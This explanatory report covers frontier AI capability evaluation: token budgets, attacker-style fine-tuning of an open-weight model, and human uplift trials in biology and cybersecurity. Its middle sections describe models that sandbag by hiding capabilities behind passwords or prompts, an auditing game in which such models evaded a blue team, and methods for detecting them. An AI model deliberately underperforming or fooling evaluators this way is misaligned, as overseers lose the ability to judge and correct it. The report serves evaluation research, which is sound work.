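Larger token budgets don't help on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, gave six Claude and GPT models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain over the score at the usual budget, or at the top of the usual range where budgets vary.

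| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

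The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets are already large.

AISI suspects that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit (*More compute, more capability*). *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) offers some support. It found that more spending raised models' success on Cybench, where they attack systems, but made no meaningful difference on a benchmark of defensive security work. If AISI is right, low caps on computation are especially misleading in tests of hacking, because an agent can usually see whether its attack worked.

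### What a flat curve proves

Researchers often plot a model's score against the number of tokens it has used. They record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, and the score at any budget is the share of runs that succeeded within it. One set of long runs therefore gives results for every smaller budget. The method can underestimate scores at small budgets, though, because an agent told it has plenty of tokens may use them less sparingly.

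If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is too low. If it has leveled off, the evaluator has some reason to stop raising the budget. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget implies a gain of less than 1 point for every tenfold increase. This label can depend on a single run. On AISI's 71 cyber challenges, with five runs each, a curve that gained one success during the last doubling would count as flat, but one that gained two would count as rising. On FrontierMath, which has 12 problems, one additional success would be enough to count as rising. By this measure, all ten models tested on the cyber challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

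A flat curve shows that more of the same resource, used in the same way, probably won't help much, but the model may not have reached its limit. Extra tokens did almost nothing on HealthBench, for example, but letting models submit more than one answer raised their success rate by 14 points. Splitting the same budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the chance of at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, though a user would benefit only if they could tell which answer was good.

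The effect of a larger token budget also depends on the task. When METR quadrupled the budget, Opus 4.5's time horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, barely changed. On AISI's cyber challenges, the same model was still improving at 50 million tokens, which is more than METR's larger budget.

Curves of score against number of attempts can be just as misleading. A model with a 20% chance per attempt of solving each task in one half of a test, and a 0.1% chance in the other half, would solve 51% of the tasks within 24 attempts and 52% within 48. That looks like a plateau, but the model would solve 82% within 1,000 attempts.

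A flat result also depends on what the team thought to try. Palisade's agents in the second contest couldn't have solved most of the challenges even with a thousand times as many tokens, because they weren't equipped to deal with other machines. The plateau would have looked the same if the model had lacked the skill. Reading the failed runs, as METR's guidelines require, is the easiest way to tell the difference. A plateau is more convincing when several teams using different methods all reach it.

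### Fine-tuning as an attacker would

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

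The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI o3, which the company had rated below the High threshold. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models were about equal on average.

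In cybersecurity, the improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. No model could complete any of the five simulated networks without hints. The researchers also tried other kinds of training and sampling, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

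This is stronger evidence than most developers provide, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But the cyber result is less reassuring than the biology one. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too soon. METR's guidelines treat giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, so a better scaffold might have raised the score. The researchers acknowledged that their scaffolds were simple and that their cyber training included no real zero-day flaws. The comparison with o3 also depends on whether OpenAI elicited o3 well enough to know that it was below High.

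Cyber fine-tuning produced larger gains in another study. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, on a set of university hacking challenges from 2.0% to 7.7% with one attempt and from 3.0% to 9.6% with two. These scores are still low, and gpt-oss may have had less to gain because it had already been trained extensively as an agent. But the result is a reason not to conclude from OpenAI's study that fine-tuning can't improve a model's hacking.

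### Whether the gap has shrunk

Developers now train models to use tools and work over many steps, which evaluators once had to arrange through scaffolding, so the gap between a basic test and a well-elicited one may have shrunk. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has some evidence of this from SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold. That gap has since narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders hadn't caught up with the newest models.

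METR's comparison of Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds suggests the same thing, as does McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models gained less on all five benchmarks from splitting a budget across ten attempts. Some of the newest models did better with one long attempt.

AISI found, however, that newer models make better use of a large token budget, so a fixed cap now hides more of their capability than it used to. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and this was true on the easier GAIA questions. Excluding the runs with the software fault, the difference the scaffold made fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points. Dangerous-capability tests are probably more like the harder questions. Astra's 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 also shows that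 a very strong model can lose much of its score to a poor setup.

Some of the apparent narrowing may come from tests that have become too easy. In May 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Better elicitation can't raise a score much when it is already near 100%, but it could still help a lot on a harder target.

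Elaborate scaffolds seem to add less to scores than they did in 2024, at least for software work, while long runs seem to add more. Missing tools and poor memory settings can still ruin a test. An evaluator with limited time should fix those first, then lengthen the runs until the score stops rising, and then try at least one different scaffold. A developer that based its safety margin on METR's 8-point gain from 2024 should measure that gain again, because the margin may now be far too small for long cyberattacks.

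## Experiments with models built to hide a capability

When a new scaffold raises an ordinary model's score from 40% to 55%, nobody knows whether the model could have reached 80%. Researchers can get around this by training a model to do badly unless a certain condition holds, such as a password in the prompt. They test it with the password to find out what it can do. A team that doesn't know the password starts from the score the model gets without it, then tries to recover the missing performance or to work out whether any is missing.

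METR suggested using these password-locked models to check its elicitation procedure. They represent models that sandbag in pursuit of some goal and models that developers have trained to fail safety tests. A developer could also hide a capability by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and only making it harder to elicit.

### Unlocking a known ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. They then fine-tuned them on correct answers, without using the password. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and math, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. One likely reason is that a worked solution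 contains much more information than a letter from A to D and is harder to memorize.

Training a model on one kind of problem often unlocked its ability on other kinds too, even some with different passwords. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognize a good answer, they could usually recover most of the performance with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. But this worked only if the demonstrations, though poor, were good enough to start from. When the researchers trained only on answers that were often wrong, performance stayed lower however many answers they used. This is a problem for tests of abilities beyond those of human experts, because there may be nobody who can write a good demonstration.

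Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were hiding a capability. An evaluator testing a new model doesn't know whether it is hiding one, and has to avoid false alarms as well as missed cases.

### The auditing game

Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI studied this harder task in a game between two teams, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. A blue team of the same size had to identify which ones did, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, tic-tac-toe and the InterCode-CTF hacking challenges.

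A model counted as sandbagging if it scored at least 10 points higher on some test with its password than without it. An honest model had to score no more than 5 points below the model it was built from. The red team could give models odd but harmless habits to confuse the blue team. The blue team could compare each model with a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the original models.

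The table shows the probability the blue team gave that each model was sandbagging on at least one test. A classification counted as correct if this probability was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
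| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified only Oak correctly, and partly by luck, because it was more suspicious of Oak's reasoning score, which reflected the model's real ability, than of its hacking score. It also wrote that Cedar, which it had misclassified, was the only model anyone should deploy.

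In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It now classified Cedar and Maple correctly but switched to the wrong answer on Oak, so it finished with two out of five. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or none right 19% of the time. The game doesn't show that the blue team was worse than chance, but it gives no sign that these methods can reliably separate sandbagging models from honest ones.

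### Why the blue team went wrong

Reading transcripts made the team suspicious of the wrong models. An AI agent that analyzed Baobab's science answers flagged the 49.9% score as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half. Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, which looked like sandbagging because the team expected a more capable model. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, because Cedar's mistakes were the kind a weaker model makes.

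Changing the prompts didn't work much better. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusually large improvements. But even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised honest models' scores, and Cedar gained less than some honest models did.

The most promising method in the first phase was a probe, a simple classifier used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to overrule its other evidence.

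In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours without flagging any honest ones. The sandbagging models sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the honest ones had no confusing habits. Success against crude sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that a method would work against a developer that had put some effort into hiding a capability.

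Fine-tuning worked much better. For each test, the team trained a model on one transcript of another model, Claude, solving a task. This raised Cedar's scores above those it achieved with its password. After the game, the researchers found that the same method raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points. The blue team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges; otherwise, it would probably have caught Oak.

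### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

Removing sandbagging means getting a model to perform as well as it can, while detecting it means finding out whether a low score was due to concealment. Training on one demonstration restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models, but it was less reliable for detection because it also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the honest comparison model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks.

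Suppose the threshold is 50%, and fine-tuning raises a model's score from 42% to 53%. The model may have been sandbagging, or the evaluators may have elicited its abilities poorly before. The cause doesn't affect the decision about safeguards, because the model can do the tasks either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers concentrate on removing any sandbagging for now.

Detection still matters for other decisions. If a model concealed its ability on one test, evaluators have reason to doubt its other scores, including those on tasks they couldn't train it on. If a developer planted the concealment, a regulator would want to know. Evaluators also need a way to check that removing the concealment worked.

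The gain from fine-tuning can also overstate how much a model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password. On tic-tac-toe, training brought most models close to a perfect score because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the winning game it had seen. Evaluators should therefore score models on tasks they can't solve by copying the demonstration. Giving an honest model the same training would also show roughly how much of the gain is ordinary improvement.

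### Other ways to detect concealment

Some researchers look for unnatural patterns in a model's answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests whether a model's right and wrong answers fit its overall ability. A model that misses easy questions but answers hard ones correctly doesn't fit. When set to wrongly flag 10% of honest runs, the test caught at least 90% of runs in which a model sandbagged selectively, but only 35% of those in which it did worse across the board. A comparison with the model's earlier scores on 40 questions caught 84% of the across-the-board cases. Together, the two tests caught 94–97% of sandbagging runs.

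These models sandbagged because of their prompts, which is probably easier to catch than trained concealment. The comparison also needs earlier scores from when the model wasn't sandbagging, and a new model has none. The comparison may be more useful for checking that the model a company offers to customers is still the one that evaluators tested.

If sandbagging is rare, most of the runs flagged by a test with a 10% false-alarm rate can be honest. Suppose 50 runs out of 1,000 involve sandbagging and the test catches 90% of them. It flags 45 sandbagging runs and 95 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged runs are real cases. A flag is a good reason to fine-tune the model, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone of sandbagging.

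The pattern of errors is also more revealing on some tasks than on others. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score lower and compared their mistakes with those of a model that really was weaker. On multiple-choice questions, up to 97% of the new errors fell on a single letter, while none of the ordinary models they tested favored one letter even 30% of the time. On tasks that required tools, the mistakes looked much more natural. Tests of hacking agents are closer to the tool tasks, so evaluators shouldn't expect error patterns to reveal much there.

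The same study includes a simpler warning sign, a score far below chance. When the researchers told Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability on four-option questions, it scored 1.2%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model must have known most of the answers to avoid them so consistently. Such a low score is good evidence of concealment, but a model that scores above chance may still be hiding a capability.

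Evaluators can also give a model the same questions under two descriptions. *Propensities Please* (2026) compares scores on harmless data-analysis questions with and without a note that describes the questions as a dangerous-capability test and threatens to remove abilities from models that score too high. If the model does much worse with the note, evaluators can suspect sandbagging without knowing its true ability. Equal scores are less informative, because a model might sandbag on both versions if it suspects the plain one is also a test.

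### Adding noise

Another method is to add random noise to a model's weights. Noise usually makes a model that isn't sandbagging worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever is suppressing the ability before it destroys the ability itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, measured this effect with an improvement ratio, the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise. A model whose score rises from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5.

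Honest models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and sandbagging ones between about 1.2 and 10. A classifier based on the ratio was right 96% of the time on models it hadn't seen. The method also worked on Mistral Large when nobody told the model to do badly but it could read a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. Its ratio was 1.5, compared with 1.08 when the note said the opposite.

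The method did much worse on the models from the auditing game. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't, with a lot of overlap. They had seen ratios of about 2 in models prompted to sandbag. The prompting might explain some of the difference, but two password-locked models in the earlier study had ratios of 3 and 5. Noise therefore seems worth trying when the test is easy to repeat, but a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

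### When fine-tuning doesn't work

Later studies have reached different conclusions about how reliably fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on multiple-choice benchmarks. When one Mistral model was prompted to do badly, fine-tuning raised its score on general-knowledge questions from 24% to 68%, while adding noise raised it only to 33%.

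With two password-locked models, showing five solved examples in the prompt reached 58% and 51%. Full fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18%, and noise reached about 16% on both. These results are almost the opposite of those in the auditing game, where prompting was unreliable and fine-tuning on one example worked.

The type of demonstration may explain much of the conflict. In the game, the blue team trained models on whole transcripts of successful work on the task. Niyigaba and colleagues used small numbers of multiple-choice questions, which Greenblatt and colleagues had found to be a slow way to unlock a model. Fine-tuning results also varied greatly between runs. Evaluators should use demonstrations that include the reasoning, repeat the training several times, and keep the best result from any method.

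Methods that alter a model's internal activity could be an alternative to fine-tuning. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), one such method did about as well on eleven password-locked models. But on a Gemma model it recovered only 44% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores.

All these results depend on how firmly the researchers trained the models to hide the capability. For their 2025 study *The Elicitation Game*, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built models whose concealment was harder to remove. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe those models as resistant to prompting on programming tasks but not to fine-tuning. They built a model that also resisted light fine-tuning. It was meant to find flaws in code but did not report the kinds that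 a weaker overseer would usually miss.

An ordinary password-locked model reported 1% of these harder flaws at first and 61% after two small steps of training on a weaker model's answers. The hardened model reported none at first and 8% after the same training. It reached 40% only after eight times the standard amount of training on unrelated conversations, and with still more training it began to produce nonsense.

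Training also damaged the honest model that the researchers had started from. It found 71% of the harder flaws before this training, but only 24–32% after the standard amounts. An evaluator who saw a score of 30% after fine-tuning might therefore conclude that the model had little capability left to uncover, when the training itself had lowered the score. This is another reason to put an honest model through the same training, and to use good demonstrations of the task itself where they exist.

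### Planted and natural concealment

Nobody knows whether concealment that a model develops on its own would be easier or harder to undo. It could be easier to catch because the model might have to work out when to sandbag and how to do it convincingly, and evaluators could read that reasoning. The red team in the auditing game trained the behavior directly, so Cedar didn't need to reason about it. In its written reasoning, Finke and colleagues' model usually identified the flaw that it then left out of its answer. The testers in that experiment couldn't see the reasoning, but a real evaluator could ask for it.

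Strategic sandbagging could also be harder to undo, because a model with a goal could adapt to the evaluators' methods. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might do well on tasks that look like training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it might never make a good attempt, leaving nothing to reward. A password-locked model does neither. Successful removal in these experiments is therefore best seen as a minimum standard. A method that can't unlock a simple password-locked model is unlikely to work on a strategic one, but success on the locked model doesn't show that it would.

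The evidence is also thin, because the final game had one blue team and only two sandbagging models, both built from the same Llama model. A method that worked on half of all such models would still succeed on both a quarter of the time. The tasks had clear right answers, so the team could find a correct demonstration and measure the improvement. Neither is easy for open-ended work such as planning a research program, where a model could also hold back by choosing a slightly worse direction.

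### What an evaluator should ask for

The most important thing for evaluators to request is fine-tuning access for every test that matters to the decision. Training Cedar on one test improved its scores on most of the others, but training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score, so evaluators worried about cyberattacks need to train the model on cyber tasks.

A helpful-only model can still hide a capability. When the blue team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, none of the models' scores rose. That training removes open refusals, but a sandbagging model gives a worse answer instead of refusing.

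Evaluators should prepare demonstrations before the model arrives. The blue team got its demonstrations from Claude, which was more capable than the models the team was testing, but an evaluator testing the most capable model available has no stronger model to use. Experts can write demonstrations for some tasks. For others, such as capture-the-flag challenges, a computer can check the answer, so evaluators can use reinforcement learning if the model succeeds at least occasionally. They should ask for enough computing time for this training.

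They should also ask to see the model's full written reasoning and to test earlier versions of it. A new version that does worse than an older one needs an explanation, and training the older one in the same way can show how much that training normally helps. The blue team wasn't allowed to make this comparison, so the game was harder in that respect than a cooperative evaluation would be.

Time also matters. In the first phase, the blue team had an average of 32 person-hours per model, and in the second it ran out of time before it could catch Oak. A developer that won't hand over its weights could run the training itself on the evaluators' examples, but the evaluators would need to keep the final test tasks private and have a way to confirm that the developer had followed their instructions.

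Evaluators without any of this access shouldn't endorse an inability argument if all they have done is change the prompts and read the transcripts. The blue team spent 160 person-hours on those methods and some probes, and the one model it cleared was sandbagging.

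## Trials with people as a check on the tasks

Even when evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do, its score measures only how well the model does alone on a proxy task. Many threat models involve a person using the model, who may ask the wrong question, trust a wrong answer, or get the right answer and still ruin the experiment. To test how much the model helps people in practice, researchers run an uplift trial, in which they give one group the model and another the same resources without it, then compare how well the two groups do.

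### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign people to the groups at random, which tends to spread skill and enthusiasm evenly between them. Without random assignment, researchers can't easily tell what caused a difference. Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a hacking competition with 958 that didn't. It found sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). But teams that use AI agents may differ from other teams in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agents helped.

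The control group usually has internet access, because a criminal without the model would still have a search engine. Without that access, the model's measured benefit would include facts that anyone can look up.

Researchers also name a primary endpoint in advance, the one outcome they will use to judge the trial. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the model affected none of them, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant by the usual 5% standard, and they could report that one.

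Statistical power, the probability that a trial detects a real effect, depends heavily on how often people succeed at the task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial needs about 80 people in each group. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, which is also a doubling, it needs about 430. Trials of very difficult tasks therefore need far more people than researchers can usually recruit.

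Finally, the participants should resemble the actor in the threat model, so a trial with undergraduates reveals little about a group of trained scientists.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a physical biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of a sensitive procedure. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

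The primary endpoint was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that the models hurt performance, since two more completions in the group with models would have put it ahead.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than either group expected, so the trial had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

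They therefore also analyzed the results from all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate is that 14% would complete it with a model, with an interval from about 7% to 26%.

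This estimate uses much more of the data than the primary endpoint does, but the researchers chose the method after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than a planned analysis. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who gets far in a task has also completed its early steps. On one of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

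Active Site ran the trial, and its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a fourfold improvement. But the results don't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

The result is also weak evidence about 2026 models. Most of the models in the trial came out before July 2025. GPT-5 arrived on the 28th day and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, so participants had little time to use them. People may also have become better at using AI since then. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, even though much laboratory work involves judging how something looks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

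### The gap between written tests and the laboratory

Models of that period did extremely well on written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. A developer looking only at this score might have expected novices with models to do far better than the control group.

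Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why they didn't. Experts write the test questions in technical language and know what to ask, while novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know how to follow it up. Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

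Zhang and colleagues instead tested novices on written and computer-based tasks, and the models helped a lot. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without models on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices were still usually wrong. The design was also weaker than the laboratory trial's, because only ten people did the written tasks and they alternated in a fixed order between working with and without models.

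The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. People can therefore under-elicit a model just as testers can, by asking vague questions or overruling a correct answer. A trial measures the model and its user together, so a disappointing result may be due to either. More practice might help, but heavier use alone probably wouldn't. On the one laboratory task where enough people succeeded to check, those who used the models most weren't significantly more likely to succeed.

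The two studies are compatible if models help more with planning laboratory work than with carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often the main barrier for untrained people in biology. Written tests are therefore reasonable proxies for the planning steps of a biological threat model, but they can greatly overstate how much a model helps with the laboratory steps.

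Developers have used smaller trials that fall between a written test and laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. An outside company graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the gain from having the model was 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. With groups this small, one unusually good participant could change the result noticeably. The plan is also only a proxy, because nobody tries to carry it out. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no trial of this kind for the other six developers it covered.

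A later model shows the same gap. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 0.57 on a written virology test, against 0.22 for experts. In a trial that asked people to write a virology protocol, those using the model still averaged 4.3 critical errors, and nobody produced a complete protocol. People using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, but those using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so some of these differences are probably due to chance or to who took part.

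### A cybersecurity trial that agents overtook

Hands-on skill is less of an obstacle in cybersecurity, because a model can give a novice commands to copy or run them for the novice. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organization RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and everyone attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end.

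Most effects were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without a model. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but randomization no longer guarantees that the two groups are similar when only finishers are compared.

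Refusals probably lowered the results. Half of the people with models had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial is therefore evidence of what novices could do with the safeguards then in place, but it can't support an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Their prompts were simple and contained no real cybersecurity knowledge. Participants in the trial had eight hours, while the agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

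There was no control group, and in one case a model saved time by using what another had left on the target, but these limitations hardly change the conclusion. RAND published the trial in May 2026, and by April anyone who could install Claude Code could do what the trial's participants couldn't. The trial had tested chatbots that advised people, while the newer agents did the work themselves.

### Software developers and code that passes its tests

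Ordinary software work offers better data on the difference between benchmark scores and practical value, because researchers can safely use real tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

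That result is now out of date, because the developers used tools from the first half of 2025. In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up with 57 developers. Those who had been in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took about 4% less, with a 95% interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true improvement is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. So the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Uplift trials on dangerous abilities will have the same problem as it becomes harder to find people willing to spend weeks without AI. Surveys avoid this problem, and METR (2026) calls them "a flawed but useful complement" to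 other evidence. But the first trial is a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR has also examined whether code that passes a benchmark would be accepted into real software projects. SWE-bench Verified counts a model's code as correct if it passes automated tests. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

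The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thought better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it didn't conclude that they were incapable of better work. We also can't assume the gap would be the same size for dangerous abilities. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code didn't work, but others because it was verbose or ignored the project's style, which wouldn't matter to an attacker writing an exploit.

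Automated tests can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI found that some coding benchmarks reject correct solutions because their tests were written for one particular fix. A developer therefore can't assume that practical ability is lower than the score.

### Volunteers and attackers

Volunteers in a trial differ from determined attackers. Hong and colleagues' participants could work only during their sessions and weren't allowed to ask anyone for help. An attacker could study at night, hire someone, or keep trying for years. But the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without getting caught. It is hard to say which differences matter more, and they may affect people with and without models differently.

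Trials also measure how typical people perform, while the danger may come from unusual ones. If nobody in a group of 77 completes a task, the true success rate could still be almost 4%, so nearly 40 out of 1,000 similar people might succeed. A larger trial would narrow the range of plausible rates, but no realistic trial could rule out a success rate of one in a thousand.

Trials are also slow. The Los Alamos researchers note that they can take months to plan and run. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. A developer about to release a new model usually can't wait that long.

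### When a trial should overrule a proxy

If people with a model do much better at a realistic task than people without it, a developer should believe that result even when the model's proxy scores are low. The participants have shown that the model helps, and the low scores may only mean that the evaluators chose the wrong proxy tasks.

A trial that finds no effect should overrule a high proxy score only if the participants resemble the actor in the threat model, the model tested is as capable as the one under review and doesn't refuse requests, and the interval excludes the amount of uplift that the developer considers dangerous. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough on its own. Suppose a developer had decided in advance that a threefold improvement for novices was too much. Hong and colleagues' interval ends at 2.62, so their trial would be good evidence that mid-2025 models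 were below that limit for similar laboratory tasks, despite high scores on written tests. If the limit were a twofold improvement, the trial couldn't settle whether the models were below it.

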